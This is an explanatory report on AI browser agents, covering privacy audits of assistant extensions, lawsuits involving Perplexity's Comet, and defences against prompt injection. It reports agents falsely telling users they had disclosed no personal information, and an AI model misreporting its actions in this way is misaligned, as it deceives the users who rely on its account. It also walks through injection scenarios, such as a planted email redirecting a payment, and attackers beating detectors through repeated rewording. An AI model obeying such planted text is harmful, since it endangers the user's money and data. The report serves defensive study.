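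Axios notes that prosecutors have used searches of this kind against people in states that restrict abortion. American investigators have also obtained a warrant for a user's ChatGPT data, which Forbes described as the first of its kind. Adam Fry, who led the Atlas product, told The Washington Post that OpenAI used memories only to improve Atlas's features. Such a commitment can limit how the company uses the data, but a court can still order the company to hand them over. Deleting the data protects users better because the company then no longer has them to hand over.

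### Traffic audits and tests of privacy

Outsiders can check some of a company's claims by recording what its software sends. Vekaria, Canino and colleagues did this in *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) for ten popular AI assistants that run as Chrome extensions, with a combined total of almost 11 million installations. The researchers routed the browser's traffic through a program that decrypted and recorded it. They then visited 20 websites with each assistant, asked it to summarize a page and asked a follow-up question. Half of the websites were private spaces such as a health portal, an email account and a university's course system.

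Nine of the ten assistants sent requests through their developers' servers. Harpa sent the full page from all 20 websites, including health records and private messages, although its Chrome store listing said the company did not collect user data. Merlin also sent what the user had typed into forms, including a Social Security number on a tax refund page. The assistants sent this information while doing an ordinary task, without any attack on the browser.

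Vekaria and colleagues found no sign that the assistants monitored scrolling, clicks or page visits when the user was not using them. However, Sider and an extension called Copilot: AI Assistant responded automatically to Google searches, so a user could invoke them without meaning to.

Some data also went to other companies. Merlin sent users' questions to Google Analytics, a service that measures how people use websites and apps. Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, a similar service, although summarizing a page does not require sharing its address with an analytics company.

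The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They posed as a wealthy millennial man from southern California with an interest in horses, then asked the assistants yes-or-no questions about the user. Four assistants answered yes to all five traits after the researchers had revealed them through searches, and still did so in a new tab. But Sider and Monica had also answered yes about age and interests in a control test, before the researchers revealed anything, so their later answers to those questions are weak evidence of profiling. Copilot: AI Assistant answered no to every question in the control test, so its change in answers is stronger evidence.

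The paper calls the collection of health records a clear violation of HIPAA, an American health privacy law. That claim is too strong, because HIPAA mainly applies to healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, and may not cover the maker of an extension that a patient has installed. The traffic recordings are strong evidence of what the assistants sent in early 2025, but they cannot show what the companies did with the data, and they did not cover Atlas or Comet.

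Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, tested eight agents, including Comet, ChatGPT Agent, Project Mariner and Claude for Chrome. They made 15 measurements using the developers' documentation and specially built websites. They counted a concern only if the agent exposed its user to a risk that the underlying browser did not, using Chrome as the comparison for agents built on Chromium. They found 30 concerns in total, with at least two for every agent.

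Seven of the 30 concerns were that a product could only use a model on someone else's servers. This is a loss of control, but it results from how the products work rather than from seven separate mistakes. Other problems were easier to fix. Director, an agent from the company Browserbase, kept cookies and other browsing data between tasks without telling users or letting them delete the data. Comet, ChatGPT Agent and Mariner also kept some data, but they disclosed this and let users delete it.

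An agent can protect users from websites but not from its developer, or the reverse. Comet was the only agent that blocked all the analytics and error-monitoring tools in one test, but it sent page content to a remote model. Browser Use was the only agent that could keep its model on the device, but Ukani and colleagues found five concerns with it and two with Comet. Browser Use accepted all cookies in some tests and separated trackers' data less thoroughly than Chrome. The researchers did not record the agents' traffic to their developers, so their good results for Comet are little evidence of what Perplexity received.

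Users cannot rely on an agent's own account of what it shared. *AgentTell* (2026) examines how an agent can reveal private information from one website through its choices on another, even when the user has forbidden this. In 34.5% of the sessions with such a leak, the agent told the user that it had disclosed no personal or account information. These leaks went to another website rather than to the developer, but a false assurance is equally unhelpful in either case.

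### Libiran v. Perplexity AI

On 27 November 2026, two Comet users from California, Sean Libiran and Megan Martin, sued Perplexity in federal court in San Francisco. They allege that Comet sent Perplexity the full address of every page they visited after they switched off its access to their browsing history, even when they had not opened the assistant. The court has not ruled on the allegations, and no independent investigation has confirmed them.

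Clubic's *Pour son navigateur un peu trop curieux* describes how Perplexity's browser allegedly reports the pages users visit. The browser is built on Chromium, which would not send this information to Perplexity by itself, but Perplexity adds its own extensions. One extension watches the active tab and notifies another, which runs the assistant's side panel, whenever the user opens a new page. The second extension then sends the page's full address to Perplexity, apparently so that the panel can suggest requests such as a summary. Each message also includes device and visitor identifiers.

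The setting was on by default and let Comet access the browsing history, navigate websites and interact with them. Clubic reports that a note beneath it said browsing data stayed on the device by default and went to Perplexity only to answer a request. Libiran and Martin say they relied on this note when they switched the setting off, around February and April 2026. CNA's *Perplexity AI's Comet collects browsing data after users try to restrict access* reports that Libiran used Comet for banking, medical research and adult entertainment, and that Martin used it to research medical conditions and legal strategies in child custody cases.

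Libiran and Martin are suing under two statutes, California's Invasion of Privacy Act and the federal Electronic Communications Privacy Act. They also rely on the right to privacy in California's constitution and accuse Perplexity of "intrusion upon seclusion" (roughly, an offensive invasion of someone's private affairs), which courts treat as a wrong even without a statute. They want the court to stop the transfers, order Perplexity to delete the data, and award damages, including $5,000 per violation under the California act. They also want to represent everyone in the United States who switched off the setting and then browsed without opening the assistant. The court has not yet certified such a class.

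A Perplexity spokesperson told CNA that the company takes privacy seriously, was reviewing the complaint and would respond in court. It had filed no response on the public docket by 30 November, according to IBTimes UK. Perplexity may argue that the setting controlled the assistant's access to past browsing, not to the address of the current page, and it could also point to its privacy notice. But if the transfers happened as alleged, they are hard to reconcile with the note that Clubic describes, because a user with the assistant closed has made no request.

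An outside researcher could test the technical claim with Vekaria and colleagues' method by visiting the same pages with the setting on and off, keeping the assistant closed, and looking for the addresses in the recorded traffic. The researcher would need the version of Comet that the plaintiffs used, because Perplexity could have changed the software since.

Traffic recordings would not show what Perplexity did with the addresses, and IBTimes UK notes that the complaint does not establish any use for profiles, advertising or training. But in April 2025, before Comet's release, chief executive Aravind Srinivas said that Perplexity was building a browser partly to learn about users outside its own app, and that it might show advertisements based on the resulting profiles, according to tportal's *Perplexity gradi preglednik, ali ne zbog vas*. His statement is good evidence of a motive for collecting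 data, but not of what Comet collected after its release.

Perplexity also faces a March 2026 lawsuit over its search engine. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Machine Accused of Sharing Data With Meta, Google* (2026) reports the allegation that trackers gave Meta and Google access to users' conversations. The lawsuit concerns a different product and different recipients, so it doesn't support the claim about Comet's setting.

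In September 2025, a San Francisco jury ordered Google to pay $425.7 million for allegedly collecting data from millions of people who had switched off a tracking feature. Google has appealed, CNA reports.

### How much data each function needs

A remote model must receive a page to summarise it. This justifies sending the page once, when the user asks, but not sending every address the user visits. A "summarise this page" button can look the same on every page, so the browser can show it without sending the company any information about which page the user is on. Suggestions tailored to the page require some information about it, but the browser could wait until the user opens the assistant to send it.

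An assistant can summarize a public page when the browser sends only the page's address. When Vekaria and colleagues asked Perplexity's Chrome extension for a summary, it sent the address and Perplexity's server fetched the page. The server could not open pages that required the user's login, so it never received their contents. For the same reason, the assistant could not have explained a patient's test result that was behind a login.

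A company can also answer a question about a page without keeping the page. Apple lets people use ChatGPT through its software without a ChatGPT account. Apple's *ChatGPT Extension & Privacy* says that OpenAI must then use the information only to fulfil the request, may not train on it, and may not store it unless the law requires it. The drawback is that the user has no saved conversation. A company might still want to keep data for a short time to investigate abuse, as OpenAI did with signed-out chats in Atlas.

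Memory requires a lasting record, but the record need not contain whole pages, and Atlas's option on macOS 26 shows that the user's own computer can summarise them. Training on users' data, by contrast, isn't needed to answer their questions. Real browsing data may help a developer build a better agent, which is a reason to ask users for it but not to take it by default.

Limiting what an agent receives is harder, because the agent may not know which information it needs until it has read the page. *PrivWeb* (2025) describes an add-on that runs on the user's device, marks private information on a page and lets the user control the agent's access to it. In a preliminary study with 15 people, the researchers found that users often misunderstood what agents did with their data. In a later test, people who used PrivWeb perceived less privacy risk and reported no extra mental effort. People can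 feel safer without sending less private information, so a test of such a filter should also measure how much still reaches the agent.

Withholding irrelevant data may even help an agent complete its task. Researchers at Brave ran two agent frameworks 1,080 times on Amazon and eBay, according to daily.dev's *Privacy risks of agentic oversharing on the Web*. Removing information irrelevant to the task raised the success rate by up to 17.9%, while telling the agents to respect the user's privacy was not enough to stop oversharing. This suggests that software should remove irrelevant data before the model receives it. Researchers can decide in advance which details are irrelevant to a shopping test, but a filter for a real inbox would have to find the one email that answers the user's question and hide the rest.

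## Defences, how they work and what they cost

Software that removes irrelevant data before the model sees it protects privacy and may also remove an attacker's instructions. Other defences leave the page as it is and limit what the agent can do after reading it. All these defences cause some failed tasks, delays or interruptions. They work alongside any resistance to prompt injection that developers have trained into the model.

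Paying an emailed invoice is a hard test for a defence, because the agent has to read text written by someone else and then spend the user's money. Suppose a roofer emails a customer an invoice for $840. The customer is signed in to webmail and a bank, and asks the agent to pay the invoice. The agent has to find the email, read the amount and account number, open the bank's website, enter those details in a payment form and submit it.

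A thief could send a second email that tells AI assistants to pay a different account, or to reply with a copy of the customer's bank statement. Or the thief could forge an invoice that looks like the roofer's but gives the thief's account number. A forged invoice needs no instruction to an AI system, and it could fool a person too.

### Detectors that screen pages

A detector checks each page for planted instructions before the agent reads it. In a set-up tested by Chen and colleagues, the harness replaces a suspicious page with a notice that it has been blocked, and the agent carries on with the task. If the detector recognised the instruction in the thief's email, the agent would never read the email.

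Legitimate pages often contain instructions too. The roofer's invoice might include a request to pay within 14 days and quote a reference number, and a detector has to let that through. To train detectors to tell the difference, Chen and colleagues built BrowseSafe++, a collection of 38,675 pairs of pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains a planted instruction, so a detector can't do well just by learning which kinds of website attackers prefer. The researchers used 29,500 pairs to train a small detector called BrowseSafe-Guard and kept the rest for testing.

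Wang and colleagues independently tested several older detectors on attacked and clean pages from five kinds of website, such as Reddit and GitHub. The ranges below cover three text formats in the first study and the five kinds of website in the second. For the first three rows, the share of missed attacks is calculated from the published accuracy and false alarm rates.

| Detector | Tested by | Attacks missed | Clean pages flagged |
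|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | Chen and colleagues | 2–8% | 1–7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Chen and colleagues | 3–4% | 14–15% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Chen and colleagues | About 20–23% | 4–5% |
| BrowseSafe (the original) | Wang and colleagues | 41–64% | 7–39% |
| WebSentinel | Wang and colleagues | 0–1% | 6–44% |

BrowseSafe-Guard has the best results, but its training and test pages came from the same collection. The original BrowseSafe, developed by some of the same researchers, missed more than half of the attacks on average in Wang and colleagues' test. A detector can evidently do much worse on attacks and pages that its developers did not collect.

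Developers can reduce false alarms by accepting more missed attacks. On pages converted to Markdown, a simple text format, BrowseSafe-Guard normally missed about 6% of attacks and flagged 7.4% of clean pages. When set to flag fewer pages, it flagged 0.9% of clean pages but missed about 16% of attacks.

An agent's own model is a poor substitute for a separate attack detector. Chen and colleagues asked models to identify pages containing attacks and, in a separate test, to carry out tasks on the same pages. In 74% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, it had flagged the page as an attack in the classification test. A separate detector helps because the harness can act on its result before the agent reads the page.

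BrowseSafe-Guard offered much less protection against an attacker who could keep trying. Chen and colleagues used it to screen pages for an agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, while an automated attacker revised its instructions after each failure. Within eight attempts, the attacker succeeded on 60% of tasks with the detector and 79% without it. Within 64 attempts, it succeeded on 84% with the detector and 94% without it. In almost all successful attacks, the page had passed the detector.

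The detector costs about $0.18 per 1,000 pages to run and takes at most about a fifth of a second per page. Its main drawback is failed tasks. With no attack present, it lowered the agent's task completion rate from 97.9% to 91.2% because it blocked about one clean page in 14.

If a detector wrongly blocks the roofer's email, the customer has to pay manually, which is inconvenient but loses them no money. A forged invoice would probably get past the detector, because it contains no instruction to divert the agent from its task.

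### Limits on moving data between sites

An attacker often needs the agent to carry information from one website to another. Wang and colleagues tested whether agents would do this by having them handle private information on one imitation website and then visit another, which contained a planted instruction to write that information into the page. Across all the site combinations tested, Atlas complied in 99 of 150 runs, and Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 of 150.

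Their defence, SOPGuard, applies the same-origin policy to the agent itself. The researchers built it into BrowserOS, an open-source AI browser. With the roofer's invoice, it would work as follows:

1. When the agent reads the email, SOPGuard stores the text with a label for the mail site.
2. When the agent extracts the account number, the number inherits that label.
3. Before the agent types the number into the bank's form, SOPGuard compares the label with the bank's origin.
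4. Because the two differ, SOPGuard pauses the agent and shows a pop-up naming both sites.
5. The agent types the number only if the customer approves.

In the researchers' tests, SOPGuard reduced the rate of unauthorised transfers to zero. Transfers that the user approves do not count as unauthorised, so the result shows that SOPGuard caught the transfers, but not that people would have refused the harmful ones. Attacks designed to defeat SOPGuard raised the rate only slightly.

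SOPGuard made tasks take 2% to 6% longer, with no statistically detectable fall in the quality of the agent's work. Wang and colleagues did not report how often the pop-up would interrupt people in everyday use. Those interruptions may be a bigger drawback than the delay.

SOPGuard's weak point is how it passes labels from one piece of text to another. It relies on the agent's own model to identify which sources it used, and an attacker could plant an instruction meant to make the model identify the wrong ones. GPT-5.4 was usually right, but a smaller model made more mistakes. SOPGuard could instead label everything the agent writes with every site the agent has read. That would remove the need for the model's judgement, but it would produce many needless pop-ups.

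Paying an invoice always moves data from the mailbox to the bank, so even a genuine payment triggers SOPGuard's pop-up. The pop-up shows the same two sites whether the account number belongs to the roofer or the thief. SOPGuard is more useful against theft of the bank statement, because a customer who only asked for a payment should be surprised to see that the agent is copying data from the bank into an email. It would not catch an instruction to forward one of the customer's other emails, since that text never leaves the mail site.

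Google described a related design for Chrome in December 2025. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) calls prompt injection the main new threat to agentic browsers. According to CyberInsider's *Google launches new security architecture for AI agents in Chrome*, the design lists, for each task, the sites the agent may only read and those where it may also write. Google says in a statement quoted in TechCrunch's *Google details security measures for Chrome's agentic features* that the browser can block data from any other site before it reaches the model.

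In the invoice example, Chrome could make the mail site read-only and let the agent read and write on the bank's site. A hijacked agent then couldn't email the bank statement or open the thief's website, but it could still pay the wrong account. This restriction becomes a problem when a legitimate task needs a site that isn't on the list, such as a payment page linked from the invoice.

Chrome also has a second model, the User Alignment Critic, which checks whether each proposed action serves the user's goal. It receives a description of the action but no unfiltered web content, so a web page cannot directly plant instructions in it, as 9to5Google explains. If the critic rejects an action, the agent must plan again, and after repeated failures Chrome returns control to the user.

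The critic should veto an attempt to email the customer's bank statement, because that has nothing to do with paying a roofer. An $840 payment to the wrong account is harder to catch because it fits the customer's request, and a critic without access to the invoice cannot check the account number. A description of the design also cannot show how often the critic blocks legitimate actions or misses harmful ones.

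Iqbal identifies a gap in Chrome's site limits. Chrome's agent hides embedded frames that come from sites unrelated to the task, but outside companies also use scripts to write content directly into a page, and the browser treats that content as the site's own. On 1,270 real web pages, the browser's standard method attributed 59% of third-party elements to the wrong party. SOPGuard also labels data by the page's origin, so it would probably make the same mistake.

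### Rules based on what a page element does

Detectors are meant to keep hostile text away from the model. Iqbal instead assumes that attackers will sometimes succeed in manipulating the model, and designed a system called INTACT to limit the consequences. Its rules depend on what each page element is and who put it there. For example, clicking a heading does nothing, so the heading's wording should not be able to make the agent press a button elsewhere.

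As a page loads, INTACT records which company's script created or changed each element, such as a link or text box, and works out what the element can do. It selects the part of the page that seems relevant and shows the model one element at a time, with the user's request and a log of the steps chosen so far. The log contains no text from other elements. The model decides whether the task requires the element and, if so, whether to click it, type in it or select an option. The harness carries out the step only if the element allows it, and it prompts the user before acting on anything from a third party.

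Iqbal tested INTACT on copies of 1,091 real web pages, each with one attack added, and instructed the model to obey any planted instructions it found. A conventional agent that read the whole page at once followed 73.1% of the attacks. With INTACT, 12.8% got through, and those could at most produce a request for the user's consent.

INTACT worked best against notes that directed the agent to act on another part of the page. Only 8 of 545 such attacks got through. Attacks succeeded more often when they directed the agent to use the hostile element itself, and most of the successful ones used a "Continue" button that looked like the next step in a form.

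Iqbal gives an example close to the invoice task. A shopper gives the agent a card number and asks it to pay, but the payment company has added an invisible box to its form for the names of the items in the cart. The conventional agent filled in the box, but INTACT did not, because the model had no access to the cart's contents when deciding about the box. INTACT also waited for the shopper's consent before entering the card details, since the payment form belonged to another company.

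This isolation makes planning slow. The median time rose from 2.5 to 83 seconds per task, although computing still cost less than half a cent. Iqbal estimates that making many of the model's decisions at the same time would reduce the delay to 12.5 seconds, but has not built that version.

Iqbal reports that isolation disrupted 3.7% of tasks, the 40 for which an AI judge rated the conventional agent's plan appropriate and INTACT's inappropriate. This may be an underestimate, because the judge gave no verdict on roughly a third of each system's plans. Those 40 make up 6.5% of the 611 tasks where it gave a verdict on both plans. Iqbal did not carry out the plans, and the judge was the same model that had made them, so neither figure is a measured failure rate.

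With INTACT, the instruction in the thief's email could not make the agent click or type anywhere else on the page. But the agent also could not copy the account number from the roofer's invoice, because it would not see the invoice when deciding what to type into the bank's form. The customer would have to open the invoice, read it, and include the account number and amount in the request. For the same reason, INTACT cannot compare several quotes on a page and select the cheapest.

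INTACT assumes that the website is trustworthy. A stranger's email reaches the screen through the mail site's own software, so INTACT would probably treat a link inside it as belonging to the mail site and click it without asking. Also, the tests covered attacks on single pages, whereas the invoice task involves two websites.

### Giving the agent less access

Detectors, site limits and element rules all leave the user's logged-in sessions available to the agent. Removing some of those sessions is simpler, and it limits the damage even if an attacker has full control of the model. In December 2025, OpenAI advised Atlas users to:

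- run the agent in logged-out mode unless the task needed an account, or sign in only to the specific sites it needed;
- check each confirmation request, including any information the agent was about to share;
- give narrow instructions, and avoid requests such as reviewing all their emails and taking "whatever action is needed".

Keeping an agent logged out is a stronger defence than giving it narrow instructions. If the agent's browser has no session with the bank and the agent cannot sign in, the bank will refuse a payment whatever the agent has read. Narrow instructions give hostile content less room to influence the agent, but do not reduce its access. OpenAI acknowledged that they make attacks harder but do not eliminate the risk.

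In logged-out mode, the agent cannot do the invoice task because it cannot open the mailbox or the bank account. It also could not do many of the email and document tasks that people give Comet.

A separate browser profile, which keeps its own cookies, is a compromise. The user could sign in to webmail there but never to the bank. A cloud browser offers similar separation. Both protect less as the user signs in to more accounts, and even sharing webmail alone is risky because it can be used to reset the passwords of other accounts.

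The customer could also divide the work. An agent signed in only to webmail would find the invoice and report the amount and account number. The customer would check them, then either pay by hand or pass them to another agent signed in only to the bank, which never reads email. A planted instruction could make the mail agent report a false number or send an email, but it could not make that agent pay anyone. Under Meta's Rule of Two, the mail agent would still need supervision, because it reads strangers' text, sees private messages and can send email.

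This arrangement leaves the customer to do the most important part of the task, deciding whether the account number is right. It saves them from searching the mailbox and perhaps from filling in the bank's form.

### Confirmation requests and supervision

Like SOPGuard and INTACT, Chrome relies on the user to make some of the final decisions. Particle.news' *Google Details Layered Chrome Safeguards for Gemini’s Agentic Browsing* lists the steps at which Chrome asks for confirmation, including opening banking and medical sites, signing in with the password manager, making purchases and sending messages. Paying the roofer could therefore require a confirmation to open the bank's site, another to sign in and probably a third to make the payment.

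A confirmation request can prevent a theft only if the user reads it and notices the problem. There is little evidence on how often users do this. In the most relevant study, the Anthropic test described earlier, only 13.6% of testers refused a dangerous request. If people treated INTACT's requests the same way, about 11% of the attacks in Iqbal's test would succeed, compared with 73.1% for the conventional agent. Almost all of that improvement would come from INTACT's rules rather than from the user. This calculation is only an illustration, because Anthropic tested a programming agent rather than a browser.

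Users also have little reason to stay alert when attacks are rare. With no attack present, INTACT would have asked for consent on 112 of the 1,091 tasks. In 58 of those, the request concerned a cookie or privacy notice, and in another 22, INTACT had misclassified one of the website's own domains as an outside company's.

Suppose one task in 10,000 meets an attack, and 12.8% of attacks lead to a consent request. Out of 10,000 tasks, about 1,030 would produce a harmless request, while attacks would produce an average of 0.13. Users would see about 8,000 harmless requests for every one caused by an attacker. Someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests is unlikely to read the next one carefully.

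An approval request that shows only "Pay $840 to your roofer?" would be almost useless, because a hijacked agent could show the same words while paying a thief. The request should also show the full account number and whether the customer has paid that account before. The harness should take these details from the bank's form and records, because the model's summary could be false.

Even with a good confirmation request, the customer has to check the account number against an earlier bill or call the roofer on a known phone number. That may well take longer than typing the number into the bank's form, so careful confirmation can protect the payment but lose most of the time the agent saved.

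Users can also watch the agent throughout the task, and Atlas required this on some sensitive sites. Someone watching might notice the agent opening an unexpected website or starting to write an email. But they could not see an instruction hidden in the page, and they would recognise a false account number only if they knew the right one. They also could not do something else while the agent worked.

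### What each defence guarantees

Detectors, Chrome's critic, narrow instructions and human attention all lower the odds of a successful attack, but an attacker who fails once may succeed with different wording. SecurityWeek's *Google Fortifies Chrome Agentic AI Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* says Chrome's layered defences aim to make attacks difficult and costly, which is a realistic aim for such measures.

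Other defences can guarantee something specific, however persuasive the attacker's text is, provided certain conditions hold.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Condition | What could still go wrong with the invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A list of permitted sites | The agent cannot use a site outside the list | The browser enforces the list and identifies each site's content correctly | The agent pays the wrong account at the permitted bank |
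| SOPGuard | The agent types no text from one site into another without approval | Every label is correct | The customer approves the wrong account number |
| INTACT | Text in one element cannot direct the agent to act on another | Scripts on the page do not tamper with INTACT's records | The customer copies the number from a forged invoice |
| No session with the bank | The agent cannot pay from the account | The agent has no other way to sign in | The agent gives the customer a false number |

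SOPGuard's guarantee is weaker than it looks in the table, because its condition depends partly on a model's judgement. Removing the session gives the clearest guarantee, because the bank enforces it without relying on a model.

None of these defences guarantees that the money goes to the roofer. A forged invoice can come from a permitted site, require no suspicious action and lead to the kind of payment the customer requested. Someone or something has to know the roofer's real account number to catch the forgery.

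For regular bills, the bank or the harness could supply that knowledge by letting the agent pay only accounts the customer has already approved, up to a set amount. Neither a planted instruction nor a forged invoice could then get the agent to send money to an unapproved account. The rule would rarely interrupt payments to familiar suppliers, but the customer would have to check and approve each new supplier's account without the agent's help.

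## How employers, agencies, websites and courts have responded

Limits that a bank or a browser enforces take time to build, and in the meantime employers, browser makers and websites have had to decide whether to allow agents. Their decisions are evidence of how organisations that could be harmed weigh the risk against the convenience. But most have other interests too, so a decision to block agents is not always a judgement about security.

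### Gartner's advice to employers

In December 2025, the advisory firm Gartner told companies to block AI browsers for the time being. Its analysts Dennis Xu, Evgeny Mirolyubov and John Watts addressed the advice to chief information security officers, according to TechNewsWorld's *Gartner Recommends Avoiding AI Browsers*. They called the browsers innovative but "too risky for general adoption by most organizations", according to APH Networks' *Security Experts Warn Companies to 'Block All AI Browsers Now'*.

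Infosecurity Magazine's *Gartner Calls For Pause on AI Browser Use* lists the dangers Gartner had in mind:

- prompt injection;
- mistakes caused by an agent's faulty reasoning;
- stolen credentials, if an agent visits a phishing site;
- expensive but incorrect purchases on the company's behalf;
- employees who tell the agent to complete their cybersecurity training for them.

Most of the items on this list would remain even if prompt injection were completely solved. A phishing site can fool an agent without hidden instructions, as the fake Walmart store did, and agents make mistakes even when nobody is attacking them. In the training example, the agent does what the employee wants. That worry is plausible, because help with course exercises was the most common single task in Perplexity's study of Comet.

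Gartner also objected that the browsers' default settings put user experience ahead of security. It advised companies to block the products only until they could manage the risks, perhaps because an employer can change some defaults. The data protection office at the University of Hong Kong passed on the warning within weeks. Its notice, University of Hong Kong's *Gartner* (2025), also mentions risk assessments and strict policies, which an organisation would need to allow any use.

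In the same month, the NCSC advised judging each use of a language model by its remaining risk. Under that advice, an employer could let an agent compare public prices but keep it out of the payroll system. Gartner's blanket rule is easier to enforce, but it also blocks low-risk uses.

### Whether a ban works

Security Boulevard's *Gartner’s AI Browser Ban* (2025), an opinion piece, calls a blanket ban futile because the technology has already spread throughout companies. If so, a ban could push employees towards tools the security team does not know about and cannot configure.

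The strength of this objection depends on how many people would ignore a ban and how much riskier their secret use would be than approved use. Suppose 30 of 100 employees would use an approved AI browser, but only five would secretly use one under a ban. The ban lowers the total risk unless a secret user is more than six times as risky as an approved one. That could happen if the company would have kept approved agents away from email and finance systems, but it is unlikely if approval would have meant little more than permission to install Comet. These numbers are invented, but an employer could estimate its own from network records and a staff survey.

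A ban on particular products also goes out of date quickly. A company that blocked Atlas in December 2025 had to decide again in July 2026, when OpenAI moved the agent into other products. Blocking Comet achieves little if employees can install Claude's extension in the browser where they are already signed in to the company's systems. A rule about which accounts an agent may use would last longer than a list of forbidden browsers.

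### What browser makers chose

Google added auto browse to ordinary Chrome, with site limits and confirmation requests. Other browser makers were more cautious, at least at first. In early 2026, the assistants in Edge and Firefox still could not act on pages.

Brave was building its own agent even though its engineers had found several weaknesses in Comet. The company may have expected to build a safer agent, or to lose users without one.

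Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has defended people's use of agents that can do more than its own assistant could. In April 2026 its corporate arm and three other organisations joined the EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which supports Perplexity against Amazon. Mozilla has its own interest in the result, because if a court treats the company behind a browser as the visitor to a website, any browser maker might be held responsible for its software's visits to websites.

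### Amazon v. Perplexity

Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity then declined to identify Comet's assistant in its user-agent string, the line of text in which a browser describes itself to a website. As a result, Amazon could not easily tell when the assistant had taken over from a customer.

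In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian law. Amazon had to show both that Perplexity accessed its computers and that it did so without authorisation.

On 9 March 2026, District Judge Maxine Chesney found that Amazon was likely to win. She wrote that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon", as quoted in MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon*. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) traces this reasoning to the earlier case *Power Ventures*, which established that a platform can withdraw another company's access even if users have consented to that access.

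Chesney issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. According to eWeek's *Amazon Wins Injunction Against Perplexity Over Comet Browser Access*, it barred Perplexity from sending agents into the protected parts of Amazon's site and required the company to destroy the data they had obtained there. She suspended the order for a week so that Perplexity could appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the order on hold on 17 March, the day it was due to take effect. Comet could therefore keep shopping on Amazon during the appeal.

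The Ninth Circuit cancelled the injunction on 4 August. Its decision depended on the first part of the claim and on how Comet works. National Law Review's *When an AI Agent Visits a Website* explains that Perplexity's servers receive screenshots and return instructions, but only the user's browser communicates with Amazon. The judges therefore concluded that the user was the one accessing Amazon, with help from Perplexity's tool. They also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal law in the defendant's favour. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit Vacates CFAA Injunction Against Perplexity's Comet AI Agent* adds that they feared a broader reading could turn ordinary users into criminals.

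Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Comet's agent "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September. Judge Milan Smith had written in the August opinion that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology" (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

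### Whose permission counts

The courts have not clearly settled whether a customer's consent outweighs Amazon's refusal. Chesney thought it did not. The Ninth Circuit did not reject that view, because it found that Perplexity probably did not access Amazon's computers and so did not need to decide whether Perplexity was authorised. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) also distinguishes access from authorisation.

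Customers have a good claim to decide how they use their own accounts. They already choose a browser, and may add a password manager or a screen reader, without asking each shop. EFF similarly argues that users, not Perplexity, operate Comet's assistant. Amazon's best reply is that Comet does more than display the store. A customer may type only "order more printer paper", and a model on Perplexity's servers then chooses each click. Perplexity therefore controls the visit in a way that an ordinary browser maker does not.

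That reply shows that Perplexity shares responsibility for the agent's visit, but that is different from breaking into a computer. The Ninth Circuit's narrow reading seems better suited to a law with criminal penalties. Contract law is a more natural way to decide which tools a shop's customers may use, and Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that the court left contract claims open.

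Cooley also points out that an agent with more autonomy, or one that communicates more directly with a website's servers, might still break the anti-hacking laws. OpenAI's cloud browser contacts websites from OpenAI's own machines, so the reasoning that protected Perplexity may not protect OpenAI. But the cloud browser is safer against prompt injection because it is separate from the user's everyday sessions. A developer worried about lawsuits would therefore have a reason to choose the less secure design.

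### Amazon's second attempt

Amazon changed its approach in September. Its amended complaint accuses Perplexity of making a false statement to the Ninth Circuit about Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Proof that those servers contacted Amazon's would undermine the main factual basis of the August decision.

At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). An employee who used Amazon directly would be harder to describe as a customer using a helpful tool. By 1 December, the district court had dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but allowed Amazon's claims about Comet's assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity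 Clear Dismissal Bid*). The ruling lets Amazon try to prove those claims but does not decide them.

Amazon also began blocking Meta's AI assistant, Muse, on 20 September, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the product. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that "an unauthorized AI agent" was violating conditions customers had agreed to. This objection relies on the customer's contract with Amazon, so it can apply even if the customer is the one accessing the site.

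Amazon told reporters that Muse does not identify itself and appears to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already said that passwords and payment details go into secure storage, where Muse cannot see them. The dispute matters for security because a stolen password can do more harm than a single unwanted order. But Amazon also complained that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages. It earns money from how people shop on its site, so it would have a reason to block rival agents even if they were perfectly secure. Its decision to block them is therefore weak evidence about how dangerous they are.

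Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison fits a browser less well than it fits a service that advertises other companies' goods and takes orders for them, because the browser's user already has an account with the shop and could place the same order by hand.

### Whether a website can recognise an agent

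A shop can enforce a ban only if it can recognise agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found that most of the 30 agents it covered do not disclose by default that they are AI. Under one proposed remedy, Web Bot Auth, an agent adds a cryptographic signature to its requests so that a website can check who sent them. But the scheme is voluntary, and an agent that identifies itself is easier to block.

In *FP-Agent*, Wang and colleagues tested whether websites could recognise agents that give no signature. They ran each of seven agents 1,000 times across the three tasks described earlier. They also recruited 56 students, who did the same tasks on their own computers and produced 546 recordings.

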